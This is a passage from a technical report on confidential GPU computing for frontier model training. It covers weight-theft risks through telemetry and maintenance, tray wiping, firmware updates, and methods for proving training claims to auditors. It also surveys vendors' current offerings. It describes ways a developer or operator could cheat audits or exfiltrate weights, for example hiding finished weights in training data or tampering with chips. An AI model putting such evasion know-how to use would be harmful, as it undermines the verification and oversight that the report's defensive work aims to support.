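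Telemetry could also carry stolen data if an attacker altered the software in the TEE. If each GPU sends 50 four-byte readings every ten seconds, the cluster sends about 14 GB a day, enough to leak a 2 TB copy of the weights in 141 days. At ten two-byte readings a minute per GPU, it would take 23 years. But a 32-byte encryption key would fit in two of those smaller messages, and the operator could use it to decrypt the checkpoints it already stores. Limiting telemetry therefore makes it hard to steal the weights directly, but protecting the keys from malicious software in the TEE requires reviewing and attesting that software.

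In NVIDIA's reference design for running a proprietary model on a customer's data, the data owner controls telemetry collection and the model provider controls the decryption keys. A developer training its own model has both roles, so it should control both telemetry collection and the keys. The design's table of contents lists a sample ownership matrix and acceptance tests for failures, which could be a starting point for an agreement with the operator.

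### Letting support staff in

Operators reasonably complain that confidential mode delays repairs. Technicians who can't see inside a tray have to ask the developer, who may be unavailable, while thousands of GPUs sit idle. Faults like the stalled all-reduce are the hardest to diagnose because neither the operator nor the developer has all the evidence. NVIDIA's own guidance partly supports the complaint, since several routine fixes end in a reboot.

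Developers reply that standing access is the main risk. If technicians can always log in, a thief needs only one technician's password at any point in a run that lasts months. Eclypsium attacked a model's weights through the hardware that operators use for maintenance. Companies that run confidential GPUs have published little about repair times, so it is hard to tell how much longer their outages last. Losing access matters little when a technician only has to replace a fan or a cable, because the operator still receives hardware health data. For a frontier model, the developer's argument seems stronger, provided the developer keeps its own engineers on call.

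A compromise is to give the operator access only with the developer's consent. In October 2026 CoreWeave announced Support Access Management, in which a customer approves access for a defined task and the access ends with the task. CoreWeave's Chen Goldberg said when announcing the wider security framework that security "cannot rest on a provider's promises about its own behavior". CoreWeave did not explain in the Support Access Management announcement how a customer could check that access has ended, or whether the approval requirement covers the management controllers. If CoreWeave runs the system that grants access, the customer still depends on CoreWeave to enforce the limits.

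Inside a TEE, the developer's software can enforce consent itself. For a tray that needs attention, the procedure could be:

1. The technician's request names the tray, the fault, the tools and a time limit.
2. The developer removes the tray from the job, withdraws its credential and wipes it.
3. Two of the developer's engineers approve the request, and a log outside the operator's control records it.
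4. The technician works on the tray, and access expires at the time limit.
5. The tray returns through the same checks as a replacement.

With Confidential Bare Metal, the developer runs the servers, so the operator's staff should have no login to the operating system, but the developer takes on more of the work of diagnosing hardware.

### Wiping a GPU before repair

Taking one faulty GPU out of service often means taking out its neighbours too. In the example cluster, a technician removes a whole tray of four GPUs. On an eight-GPU server that uses NVIDIA's Confidential Containers, the operator can't keep seven GPUs working when one fails, because all eight must be assigned to the same virtual machine.

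A reset normally clears the GPU, but a badly damaged GPU may be unable to complete one. GPU memory usually loses its contents within minutes without power, so the tray should stay switched off for an agreed time before anyone opens it. An operator who controls the power could skip this step, and the developer could not verify whether the tray had stayed off. Disks keep their contents without power, so the tray should write only encrypted data to them and never store the key there.

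Wiping trays matters more over a whole run than for a single repair. About 270 trays would leave the cluster in 90 days, or about 15 for each of the 18 positions in a rack. If none were wiped, an operator who recovered the memory of one tray from each position would have pieces that together cover the entire model, though from different points in training.

Wiping a GPU before returning it erases the memory contents from the moment of failure, which the manufacturer's engineers would like to have when investigating a silent fault. The developer can help by running the self-test before the wipe and sending the test's inputs and wrong answers with the GPU. The developer should also remove the GPU from its list of enrolled devices, so that the GPU cannot rejoin the cluster without a new check after weeks outside the developer's control.

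### Updating firmware during a run

At least one new firmware version will probably come out during a 90-day run. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists the supported combinations of firmware, driver and confidential mode. NVIDIA does not support downgrading Hopper servers from firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier, so a developer who updates from 1.7.1 to 1.8.0 and finds that training is slower would need an unsupported downgrade to go back.

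Updating one component can also require updating others. NVIDIA supports fewer combinations of CUDA and driver versions in confidential mode than in ordinary mode, so a new driver may require a new version of the training software. The new image has a new measurement, which the verifier needs before the first tray restarts. On Intel and AMD servers, the CPU security firmware updates that Nertney describes require rebooting the host, which stops every virtual machine on it.

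If an update takes 30 minutes per rack, updating 114 racks one at a time takes 57 hours, with the other 113 still training. In theory, this loses as much computation as stopping the whole cluster for half an hour. In practice it would lose more, because the job has to adjust each time a rack leaves or returns. But a bad update would break one rack instead of 114. The developer can get most of that safety by updating a single rack, training on it for a day and then updating the others together.

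The operator should announce each update in advance with the expected firmware hashes, so that the developer can check them against the manufacturer's signed values. An unannounced change would look like an attack at the next attestation. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw, the developer should stop the job and update every rack at once, because a rolling update would leave the last rack exposed for more than two days.

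## Proving claims about a training run to outsiders

A regulator, treaty partner, auditor or customer may want evidence of how a developer trained a model. They can't assume the developer is honest, and it may own the cluster and control every machine in it. Attestation can still help, because a TEE should resist tampering even by the machine's owner. But a valid attestation report shows only that certain code ran on certain hardware, which is not enough to support a claim about a model.

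### Building a record of the run

Suppose the developer claims that it trained the example model with less than 10^26 operations and without dataset D, perhaps a collection of dangerous biology papers. Software in the attested trays can record evidence as the job runs:

1. Before the first step, it logs the measurement of the training program and its settings, a hash of the starting weights, and hashes of the data files.
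2. After each step, it logs which batches the job used, how many tokens it processed, and the hash of the previous log entry.
3. At each checkpoint, it logs the hash of the manifest.
4. At the end, it logs the hash of the final weights and signs the last entry with a key that the trays' attestation reports contain.

Each log entry contains the hash of the one before it, so anyone who changes an early entry has to change every later one. An outside auditor should receive the latest hash every day so that the developer cannot discard one log and present another. With one entry per ten-second step, a 90-day run produces about 778,000 entries, which fit in less than 1 GB at 1 KB each.

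| Record | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement of the program | this code ran | whether the code does what the developer describes |
| Hash of the starting weights | the run began from this point | any training that produced those weights |
| Hashes of the data files | the job read these files | whether they contain D in altered form |
| Count of tokens and operations | this run stayed below 10^26 | computation outside the run |
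| Chained log and final hash | all of this belongs to one model | models derived from it later |

A common estimate for training is six operations per parameter per token. With one trillion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, the example job takes about 6 × 10^25 operations, comfortably below the limit. The software has to calculate this from the model's design and the tokens processed, because full confidential mode turns off the GPU's performance counters. The claim also has to define what counts as an operation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the operations a model needs from those the hardware performs, which include recomputing results that were discarded to save memory. If the job recomputed its whole forward pass, the count would rise to 8 × 10^25.

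The claim about D is harder to support. An auditor who only compares hashes would miss a lightly edited copy. A better test is to search the training files for passages similar to D, inside a TEE so that the developer doesn't have to hand over its data.

Parts of this system exist as prototypes. *AIBoMGen* (2026) produces a signed bill of materials that links a dataset and a training job to the resulting model, but it supports only classification and regression on images and tables. *PAL\*M* (2026) extends an earlier TEE method from classifiers to large generative models. It includes GPU attestation and handles datasets too large for the TEE's memory that the job reads in random order.

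### When the code does not mean what the claim says

A measurement identifies a program but does not show what the program does. Baker and colleagues describe "training" code that reads finished weights hidden in the data and writes them over the model. The hashes would match and the log would be genuine, but the operation count and the list of data would reflect work unrelated to the final model.

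One proposal is to restrict how the developer writes the training program. Separate functions would compute the loss from a batch and the current weights, compute the gradient of that loss, and update the weights. The gradient is g_i = ∇L(W_i, X_i) and the update is W_{i+1} = W_i + u(g_1, …, g_i), where W_i is the weights at step i, X_i is the batch and u is the update rule. The auditor supplies the code that connects the functions and runs each one in a sandbox. The auditor can also limit u to, say, 10,000 characters of Python and check the gradients with a different program. A cheating developer then has much less room to hide anything, except in the loss function, which contains the whole model. The auditor has to examine the loss function more closely, perhaps with an AI model that reads code.

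Code written this way may be too slow for the real run. The developer can submit both a fast version and a restricted one, and the auditor can check that they give nearly the same results.

The starting weights need a similar restriction, because a developer could begin with a model that it had already trained on D. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) derives the random seed from a hash of the dataset and a 32-bit number that the developer chooses. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single bit of the data changes both, so a developer can't easily find a second dataset that fits the same finished model. The method does not apply to reinforcement learning, because the data does not exist before training starts.

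### An owner with physical access

An owner can take servers apart in private, for months if necessary. Shavit's early proposal for monitoring training, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), accepts that someone with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's attestation and its firmware checks. The TEE.fail attack has since defeated Intel's attestation with a memory probe. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current and next-generation AI chips are robust, and consider the flaws hard to fix because replacing chips might cost billions of dollars.

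Shavit proposes inspecting a random sample of chips for damage, either in the data centre or at a neutral site. Most attacks on a chip leave marks that are hard to hide, especially if the chip has tamper-evident packaging. An attacker might remove a probe from the memory bus without leaving marks, so the auditor would also want seals or cameras on the servers.

The number of trays that must sign the log affects how well sampling works. If any one of the example cluster's 2,052 compute trays can sign the log, the owner has to compromise only one, and inspectors who open 200 trays would have about a 10% chance of finding it. But all 114 racks hold the same weights after each step, so a tray in every rack can sign the same hash. If the auditor requires signatures from at least 58 racks, the owner has to compromise at least 58 trays, and the same inspection would have a chance of over 99% of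 finding at least one of them.

### Re-running random parts of the job

An auditor can get evidence that does not depend on the owner's chips by repeating some of the training on other machines. The auditor starts from a logged checkpoint, trains on the logged batches and compares the result with the next logged checkpoint. Choi and colleagues measure the error as the distance between the two, divided by the distance the weights moved during that segment. If the weights moved 100 units and the repeated run ended 2 units from the logged checkpoint, the error is about 0.02. The auditor decides in advance how much error to accept.

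With a checkpoint every five minutes, the example job has 25,920 segments. Repeating 300 of them takes 25 hours on a cluster of the same size, or 1.2% of the original run's time. A single rack would need about 119 days. If the developer secretly trained on D in 1% of the segments, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If it did so in only ten segments, the chance falls to 11%.

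Keeping every checkpoint for this purpose would take 311 PB of storage. The auditor can avoid this by choosing segments during the run. After the developer logs the hash of a new checkpoint, the auditor draws a random number to decide whether the developer must keep that checkpoint and the one before it, so the developer cannot predict which segments the auditor will repeat. For 300 segments, the developer stores at most 7.2 PB.

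Choi and colleagues also found a test that takes less compute because it doesn't require training. A model usually does better on data it has just seen than on similar data it has never seen. They measured this effect on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 that they trained on about 8.8 billion tokens, and on published Pythia models with up to one billion parameters. Testing 1% of the data in each segment takes about 1.3% as much compute as the original training. In one experiment, they joined two separate GPT-2 runs and presented them as one. The weights changed abruptly at the join, and the later checkpoints did no better on the data from before it than on unseen data.

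The test cannot find added data that the auditor doesn't know about, and Choi and colleagues warn that their methods would miss modest additions to a few segments. The claim about D is easier to check in this respect, because an auditor with a copy of D can test for it directly. The effect fades as training continues, so the auditor should test checkpoints from throughout the run, not only the final weights.

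Two honest runs also rarely match exactly, because small rounding differences grow from step to step. *OVIG* (2026) repeats committed intervals on other devices and allows for these differences. *OPEN-1B* (2026) eliminates the differences, so anyone can repeat any step of its language model's training bit for bit, even on a laptop processor. It publishes the data, a hash for every step and a checkpoint every 100 steps. Exact repeatability made the model's main matrix operations several times slower than the standard version.

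If rerunning the training reproduces its results exactly, the auditor and the developer can also settle a dispute efficiently. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes a method in which they compare hashes halfway through the run, then halfway through the part where they disagree, and so on until they find the disputed step. In the example job, finding the step would take about 20 comparisons. A judge then has to examine only that step. The paper demonstrates the method by training ResNet-50 (23 million parameters) and fine-tuning GPT-2.

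### Computation that never entered the log

Outsiders can't use even a perfect log of one training run to learn about a second run on other machines. Baker and colleagues therefore separate checking a developer's declared uses of compute from checking that it has no undeclared uses, on known or hidden clusters.

On a known cluster, the auditor can compare the declared work with the most the chips could have done. Suppose each GPU in the example cluster can perform at most 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. Over 90 days, the cluster could perform 1.6 × 10^26 operations, so it would reach the limit in the claim only by running at 63% of its peak speed. Baker and colleagues report that training commonly reaches about 50%, which would give 8 × 10^25. The auditor could therefore be fairly confident that the cluster stayed below the limit in that time, even without trusting the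 log. Over 180 days, 31% of peak speed would be enough to reach the limit, so chip-hours alone could not show that the cluster stayed below it. Lower-precision arithmetic would also weaken the argument, because GPUs can do more of it per second.

The auditor needs an inventory of chips to find hidden clusters. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) starts from a compute threshold, the amount of computing power above which someone could break an agreement. Parties must verify everything above it, so the agreement has to specify which chips to track. The paper covers specialised AI chips but not consumer GPUs or ordinary CPUs. Shavit suggests tracking AI chips from the few factories that make them. Many older chips lack suitable security features and may be impossible to find, but they should matter less as newer chips get faster.

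Shavit also wants each chip's firmware to save a copy of the weights in its memory at random times and keep a hash of it. An inspector later asks the developer to match each hash to a record of the training run that produced it. If a chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, it has a 95% chance of saving at least one in 30 days. A run of 1.27 × 10^26 operations would occupy about 4,000 H100s for a year. If the owner has 100,000 chips, inspecting one at random finds evidence of the run with probability 0.04 × 0.95, or about 3.8%, so 60 inspections a year give a 90% chance of catching it. An owner of 10 million chips would need about 6,000 inspections. The guarantee applies only to runs that reach at least twice the compute limit, because a snapshot from the first half would show a model still within the limit.

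The developer could also fail to report some of the work its chips logged. Baker and colleagues suggest that each chip keep a secure count of the records it has signed, so the auditor can spot missing ones.

### Watching the cables and the power

An auditor can also limit what leaves the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a device that hashes all traffic between a data centre and the outside world. It also rewrites packet headers and evens out timing, because a developer could hide messages in either. The auditor receives only hashes and can later ask for the data behind any of them. Optical splitters let the developer see everything the device sends to the auditor. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

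The device would make it hard for the developer to get the finished weights of a secret training run out over the monitored cables, though it would not stop the run itself. The design assumes that someone guards the building against other ways of removing the weights, such as carrying out a disk. Cankaya and colleagues have specified the device but not built it. They expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

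Taps inside the cluster would reveal more, but they record only ciphertext if the GPUs encrypt their gradients. Baker and colleagues suggest giving the keys to chips that the developer supervises, or turning encryption off in normal operation and testing encryption on a small part of the cluster. Turning encryption off would suit a developer that owns its data centre much better than one that rents.

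Power use and other physical measurements provide independent evidence. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a facility's electricity use and looks for the regular pattern that training steps produce and serving a finished model does not. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) identified 94 to 100% of training runs from physical measurements. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) used readings from the GPUs themselves and made no mistakes on undisguised workloads across nine GPUs. Operators can make detection harder by disguising their training, but this often slows it down. These methods can alert an auditor to undeclared training in a known building, but they do not reveal which data the model learned from.

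### Changes to the model after the run

The final hash in the log belongs to one exact set of weights. If the developer later fine-tunes the model on a billion tokens from D, that takes about 6 × 10^21 operations, or 0.006% of the limit in the claim. One rack could finish in about a day, and this is far too little computation for chip inspections to catch. Shavit acknowledges that his system does not cover fine-tuning on this scale and that developers can copy finished weights without being detected.

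An outsider who uses the model can at least check that it is the one whose test results are in a public log. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that connects a model's hash to its test results and then to each answer a user receives. The developer loads its model into a TEE and the auditor loads its tests. The TEE runs the tests and publishes a signed result in the log. When someone later uses the model, a TEE checks its hash against the log and signs each answer.

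The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which have no GPU. Schnabl and colleagues compressed the model to 4 bits per parameter and sent 500 prompts for each of three tests. The prototype produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a GPU without a TEE. They report that the enclave costs 2.2 times as much as ordinary CPUs and 21.7 times as much as a GPU, but the second figure compares the GPU with a CPU outside the enclave. By their own prices, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on the GPU, a difference of 48 times. They think a confidential GPU could reduce the overhead to about five times.

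Distillation, in which a new model learns from the answers of an older one, leaves a different gap in the log. If the older model trained on D, the new one can learn some of what D contains even though D never appears in the new model's log. The log should therefore record the hash of the model that wrote any generated text, so that the auditor can ask for that model's log as well. If the text came from an outside company's model, there may be no log to ask for. The claim also has to specify whether the 10^26 limit includes the operations used to generate the text.

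### Keeping trade secrets

The log can reveal trade secrets. If the developer published a plain hash of every training document, a publisher could hash its own books and look for matches, and a rival could do the same to learn where the data came from. The developer can prevent this by adding a secret random number to each document before hashing it and revealing the numbers only inside a protected machine.

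Baker and colleagues propose running the checks on a trusted cluster that both sides guard. The auditor provides and secures the computers so that it can trust the results. The developer controls what leaves the cluster and can limit the output to a few bits, such as "pass" or "fail". A confidential GPU server could do the same job more simply, provided that both sides trust the chip maker. The UK's AI Security Institute has already tried confidential testing of this kind in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

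A TEE can also protect the auditor's secrets, such as a list of dangerous genetic sequences that the auditor does not want to give to the developer.

Parties who trust different chip makers can repeat the same check on several kinds of TEE, and each can rely on the result from the one it trusts. But Schnabl and colleagues point out that this weakens secrecy, since breaking any one of the TEEs exposes the model.

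### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince an auditor that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs. The auditor has to trust the mathematics and the software that checks the proof, but not the developer's hardware. Producing the proof is difficult because the developer has to express the training arithmetic as mathematical constraints and show that the computation satisfied them.

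*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) reports that one system took 16.7 seconds to produce a training proof for a small network that reads handwritten digits, compared with 1.5 seconds for the training itself. Checking the proof took 1.2 seconds. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than running a finished model because it lasts longer, involves randomness and carries its state from step to step.

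Newer methods need less computation because they prove less. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers only a small set of added parameters and takes about 17 seconds for each step on 2,048 tokens, or about 47 hours for 10,000 steps. If each step processes one sequence, they cover about 20 million tokens, and the example job processes nearly 500,000 times as many. The final proof is about 4 MB, and a laptop checks it in 0.2 seconds. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) certifies the outcome of training, and it does this for a large model faster than earlier systems could prove one step of a much smaller one. Such a certificate might satisfy a customer who wants to know that the weights match a declared dataset, but it would not necessarily establish how many operations the developer used.

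### Choosing the evidence

| Method | Extra work | What the auditor has to trust | Scale of published tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | 10 to 13% longer training in tests on eight GPUs | chip makers, firmware and the owner's inability to extract keys | confidential training of models with about 40 billion parameters, without a log for outsiders |
| Re-running segments | about 1% of the run; several times slower matrix operations for exact matches | the machines that repeat the work and the random choice of segments | GPT-2 with 124 million parameters; OPEN-1B |
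| Cryptographic proof | about 11 times the training time for a small network | the mathematics and the checking software | small networks and limited fine-tuning of language models |

None of these methods detects computation that the developer hides, so each needs to be combined with a chip inventory or inspections. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates verifying training records, including proving that certain operations did not take place, as still requiring research and development.

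A customer who mainly worries about mistakes or a careless supplier could reasonably accept an attested log. A regulator should also rerun random segments of the training, since the developer may own the hardware and have a strong reason to tamper with it. Treaty partners would also need inspections, a trusted cluster and a shared list of chips, and they may still distrust the company that made the chips. Baker and colleagues recommend adding protected channels for whistleblowers and interviews with staff, which require little new technology. A large secret run would probably involve many people who could report it.

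Whichever method the auditor prefers, the developer has to prepare before the first training step. Afterwards, it cannot set the random seed, save the order of the data or recover deleted checkpoints.

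## Judging how close today's systems come to confidential frontier training

Most of the evidence suppliers offer for confidential AI comes from inference, running a finished model to answer requests. An inference service can fit on one server or rack, and its weights do not change. A frontier training run lasts months, uses thousands of GPUs that constantly exchange data, and depends on code that many engineers keep changing. To judge a supplier's claim of "confidential training at scale", a developer needs to know which of these jobs the supplier has protected and on how many GPUs.

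### Where each job is easier to protect

| Feature | Inference on one server or rack | Training on the example cluster | Easier to protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPUs and GPUs that handle plaintext | 10 to 108 | 12,312 | inference |
| Links between GPUs | NVLink | NVLink, plus a network joining 114 racks | inference |
| Weights | fixed, so one hash identifies them | new after every step | inference |
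| Software | one approved image can run for weeks | engineers change it during the run | inference |
| A failed GPU | another server takes over | the whole job waits | inference |
| A tampered GPU | wrong answers from one server | errors in every copy of the model | inference |
| Who can send input | any customer | the developer's own staff | training |
| Whose secrets are at stake | the developer's and its customers' | mostly the developer's | training |
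| Start-up delay | customers may have to wait | a tiny part of a long run | training |

The work created by code changes is easy to underestimate. If engineers update the training program twice a week, a 90-day run needs about 26 approved images, and someone has to review each one and register its measurement. Confidential Bare Metal does little to restrain those engineers, because NVIDIA treats the tenant's host software and administrators as trusted in that mode.

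Fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model with a small amount of extra training, often fits on one server and is nearly as easy to protect as inference. Reinforcement learning is harder to protect because many inference servers generate answers while a training job updates the model using them. The job must then send the new weights to all those servers over links that also need encryption.

### Estimating the slowdown

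A simple formula gives a first estimate of how much encryption slows a training job. Let f be the share of an ordinary step that the GPUs spend waiting for communication that cannot overlap with computing. Let b be the share of normal bandwidth that remains after encryption. The waiting then takes 1/b times as long, so the step takes S times as long:

S = 1 + f(1/b − 1)

Suppose a ten-second step includes two seconds of waiting, so f is 0.2. If b is 0.9, the wait grows to 2.2 seconds and S is 1.02. If b is 0.1, the wait grows to 20 seconds and S is 2.8.

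| Path | b | S if f = 0.05 | S if f = 0.2 | S if f = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network encryption at line rate, losing only the extra bytes | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| Encrypted NVLink, from the all-reduce test on B200s | 0.84 | 1.01 | 1.04 | 1.10 |
| 800 Gb/s network reached through a bounce buffer at 10 GB/s | 0.10 | 1.45 | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| The same at 3.5 GB/s | 0.035 | 2.4 | 6.5 | 14.8 |

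If GPUDirect RDMA is unavailable, a job spread over several racks probably slows down at least as much as the third row shows, because its gradients then go through the bounce buffer. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* gives no measurements for traffic between servers. If sending and receiving gradients have to share the one CPU core that serves each GPU's secure session, b could fall to about 0.05, which gives a slowdown of 4.8 when f is 0.2.

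Most jobs use both NVLink and the network between racks, so each needs its own term. Suppose the GPUs spend 15% of the step waiting for NVLink, with b at 0.84, and another 5% waiting for the network, with b at 0.1. The step then takes 1 + 0.15 × 0.19 + 0.05 × 9 = 1.48 times as long. The network accounts for a quarter of the original waiting but 94% of the slowdown. A supplier that quotes only an NVLink figure therefore omits the number that matters most for a large cluster.

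The formula can also underestimate the slowdown. Suppose the example job runs its 1.1-second transfer between racks during ten seconds of computing. Then f is zero, and the formula predicts no slowdown. But at a b of 0.1 the transfer takes 11 seconds, one second longer than the computing, so the step takes at least 10% longer.

The formula also leaves out fixed delays. When Asad and Grunseid ran a 9-billion-parameter model on one B200, each text-generation step required about 185 separate launches of GPU work. Confidential mode added about 12 microseconds to each launch, and the step grew from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds. The formula would predict no loss, because a single GPU doesn't wait for other GPUs. To correct for this, the developer can multiply the number of launches by the delay added to each and divide by the length of the step. Asad and Grunseid found that each launch took about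 27 microseconds longer in an eight-GPU group, so the correction for a ten-second training step with 10,000 launches is 2.7%.

Lower bandwidth cannot fully explain one of their training results. Training a 41-billion-parameter model in FP8, an 8-bit number format, took 18.0 seconds per step in confidential mode and 14.5 seconds without it, a slowdown of 24%. Even if the GPUs did nothing but communicate, a b of 0.84 could slow them by only 19%. Asad and Grunseid suggest that 8-bit arithmetic shortens the step and so makes communication a larger part of it. That explanation does not fit, because their 8-bit steps were longer than their 16-bit steps in both modes. They recommend 16-bit arithmetic for confidential training, which is sensible whatever the cause.

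### Adding start-up, checkpoints and recovery

The whole run takes roughly u + D × S/(1 − c − r), where u is the start-up time, D is the time the job would need in ordinary mode without interruptions, and c and r are the shares of time lost to checkpoints and restarts.

The table applies this to a job with a D of 90 days and an f of 0.2, using the earlier estimates for asynchronous checkpoints and 3.9 interruptions a day. Suppliers have not published recovery times, so the table uses assumed restart times of five minutes in ordinary mode and ten in confidential mode. It leaves out start-up because even an hour would be only 0.05% of the run.

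| | Ordinary mode | Confidential, b = 0.9 | Confidential, b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training without interruptions | 90 days | 92 days | 252 days |
| Lost to checkpoints | 0.16% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Lost to restarts | 1.4% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Whole run | 91.4 days | 94.9 days | 260 days |

With fast encryption, the run takes about 3.5 days longer and uses about 690,000 more GPU-hours. Encryption adds about 2 of those days and slower restarts add about 1.3, so a developer should ask about a supplier's recovery time as well as its bandwidth.

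Other overheads are small. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode reserved 700 MB of a B200's memory, had almost no effect on the speed of arithmetic and did not raise power use.

### What companies have measured

The claim that confidential inference runs at "up to 98%" of normal speed comes from tests that NVIDIA published in July 2026. Its engineers used an HGX B300 server with a virtual machine protected by Intel TDX. They ran an 8-bit version of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a mixture-of-experts model with 397 billion parameters, using the SGLang software. They sent 4 to 256 requests at once, with inputs of 1,024 or 8,192 tokens and outputs of 1,024 tokens, then repeated the tests with confidential mode off.

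Across the 14 combinations, throughput per GPU fell by 1.0% to 7.5%, with an average loss of 3.9%. Only two reached at least 98% of normal speed. The average loss was 4.9% with the short inputs and 2.8% with the long ones.

Customers may see larger performance losses than NVIDIA measured. NVIDIA ran the tests with its changes to SGLang and FlashInfer, which reduce the overhead of confidential mode. It also ran the baseline without an SGLang option that can speed up small all-reduces, so a better-tuned baseline might have widened the gap. NVIDIA says it measured the time to the first token but leaves it out of the results table.

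Software strongly affects how much throughput is lost to confidential computing. Asad and Grunseid found that an unmodified version of SGLang lost 34 to 39% of its throughput on one B200. With changes like NVIDIA's, the loss on a different model was usually around 1%.

The loss also depends on the length of the answers. A model first reads the whole prompt, which requires large all-reduces if several GPUs share each layer. It then writes the answer one token at a time, with little traffic. On eight B200s, the loss fell from 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens to 1.1% for answers of 2,048, because the first stage made up a smaller share of the work. Training has no such low-traffic stage, since every step processes whole sequences forwards and backwards, so a low loss on long answers is a poor guide to training.

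Published tests of confidential training are much smaller than a frontier run. Searches of arXiv, news sites and the wider web on 4 December 2026 found no confidential training run on more than one eight-GPU server, though a company could have completed a larger one without publishing it. The largest tests found, by Asad and Grunseid and by Verma and Drean, used eight GPUs each. The example cluster has 1,026 times as many GPUs, and its model has at least 14 times as many parameters as any model trained in those tests.

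Lee and colleagues measured much larger slowdowns, but these came from software encryption, so they are a poor guide to Blackwell. According to *EnclaveX*, there are few thorough evaluations of systems that combine CPU and GPU TEEs.

NVIDIA, Confidential.ai (where Asad and Grunseid work) and Tinfoil (the company behind Verma and Drean's tests) all sell confidential computing or services built on it. Their results are detailed enough to be useful, but an independent group should repeat them.

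### What companies have shipped

Customers can already buy confidential inference. In September 2026 Cohere added it to Model Vault, a service that gives each customer a dedicated deployment of Cohere's models. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that Cohere registers the approved hardware and software measurements with Intel's attestation service. Cohere says that every answer comes with an attestation report, but Kerner could not establish whether verification happens for each request or only when the machine starts.

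Apple also uses confidential GPUs. NVIDIA says its GPUs now run inference for Private Cloud Compute, Apple's service for AI requests, as the service expands to Google Cloud. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) lists the protections there, which include Intel TDX, Blackwell GPUs, Google's Titan security chip and open-source host software, but does not give the number of GPUs.

Google Cloud also rents confidential G4 virtual machines with RTX PRO 6000 GPUs, which were in preview in June 2026 and generally available by October. According to ServerNews, they are meant for inference and fine-tuning. Google's Confidential Space lets several organisations pool data for training on H100s without showing it to one another.

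Corvex's B200 deployment, announced in March 2026, is closer to what a training cluster needs because it encrypts NVLink. Corvex claims "near-native performance" but publishes no performance figures, and it doesn't say how many servers it deployed or describe a training run. The announcement is evidence that a cloud company can operate encrypted NVLink, but not that thousands of GPUs can train together this way.

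Some companies use the word "training" for much smaller jobs. Phala's marketing page, *Private Training*, lists jobs on one to four H100 or H200 GPUs. One continues training an 8-billion-parameter model on 1.2 billion tokens, while the example job would read more than 8,000 times as many tokens. Another fine-tunes a 70-billion-parameter model on four H200s with QLoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added parameters. Phala also mentions encrypted gradients moving between servers, but every job it lists is small enough for one server.

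### What companies have announced

Google Cloud's plan for rack-scale confidential computing on bare metal is the closest match to the example cluster. ServerNews reports that the plan covers A4X Max, which uses the same GB300 NVL72 racks as the example. Google Cloud already offers A4X Max without this protection and designed it for clusters of tens of thousands of GPUs. The October 2026 reports give no date for the confidential version. The protected unit is a single rack, so a customer could rent 114 confidential racks and still have to protect the network between them.

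Google's A5X instances, built on Vera Rubin NVL72 racks, are much larger. IT-Online's *Nvidid, Google Cloud partner on agentic and physical AI* (2026) reports clusters of up to 80,000 GPUs on one site and 960,000 across several. dpa-AFX (2026) reported in October that A5X would become generally available in November. These figures describe network capacity. The confidential product in the April announcement was the much smaller G4 machine. A5X is bare-metal, so Google may later include it in the rack-scale plan, but the October reports name only A4X Max.

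According to an automatically written MarketBeat report on an NVIDIA event, NVIDIA's Ian Buck said production exceeds 1,000 Vera Rubin racks a month. That is enough for almost nine clusters of 114 racks, so a shortage of racks does not explain the lack of published confidential runs.

In November 2026 AMD announced that its CPUs host TPU 8tx, Google's first TPU system with hardware-enforced confidential computing. IT-Online's *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI* (2026) lists inference, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as the system's intended uses but does not mention training a frontier model from scratch. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* suggests that Google chose AMD because its audited confidential software runs only on x86 processors. Axion and the Grace CPU in A4X Max are both Arm chips, so a customer should ask Google how it will protect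 the CPU side of A4X Max racks.

The security framework that CoreWeave announced in October 2026 mixes existing services with intentions:

| Part of the framework | Status in the announcement | What a training customer still has to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Customer-held keys for stored data | available | which machine encrypts the data |
| Customer approval for support staff | available | how to check that access has ended |
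| Attestation services | available | which devices they cover |
| Protection of data in use | CoreWeave "intends" to extend it | when it will cover more than selected servers |
| No use of customer data to improve CoreWeave's models | a promise | how anyone would detect a breach |
| MACsec encryption on the backbone | in use | whether anything encrypts traffic inside the cluster |

The part that would keep weights secret during training is missing. CoreWeave names only one server for it, the HGX Rubin NVL8, which has eight GPUs.

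### Ten questions for a supplier

For many of these questions, the best evidence is a test the developer runs on two racks, the smallest setup that includes the network between racks. The test will not reveal every problem that appears at 114 racks, but it will expose a missing RDMA path or plaintext in the host's memory.

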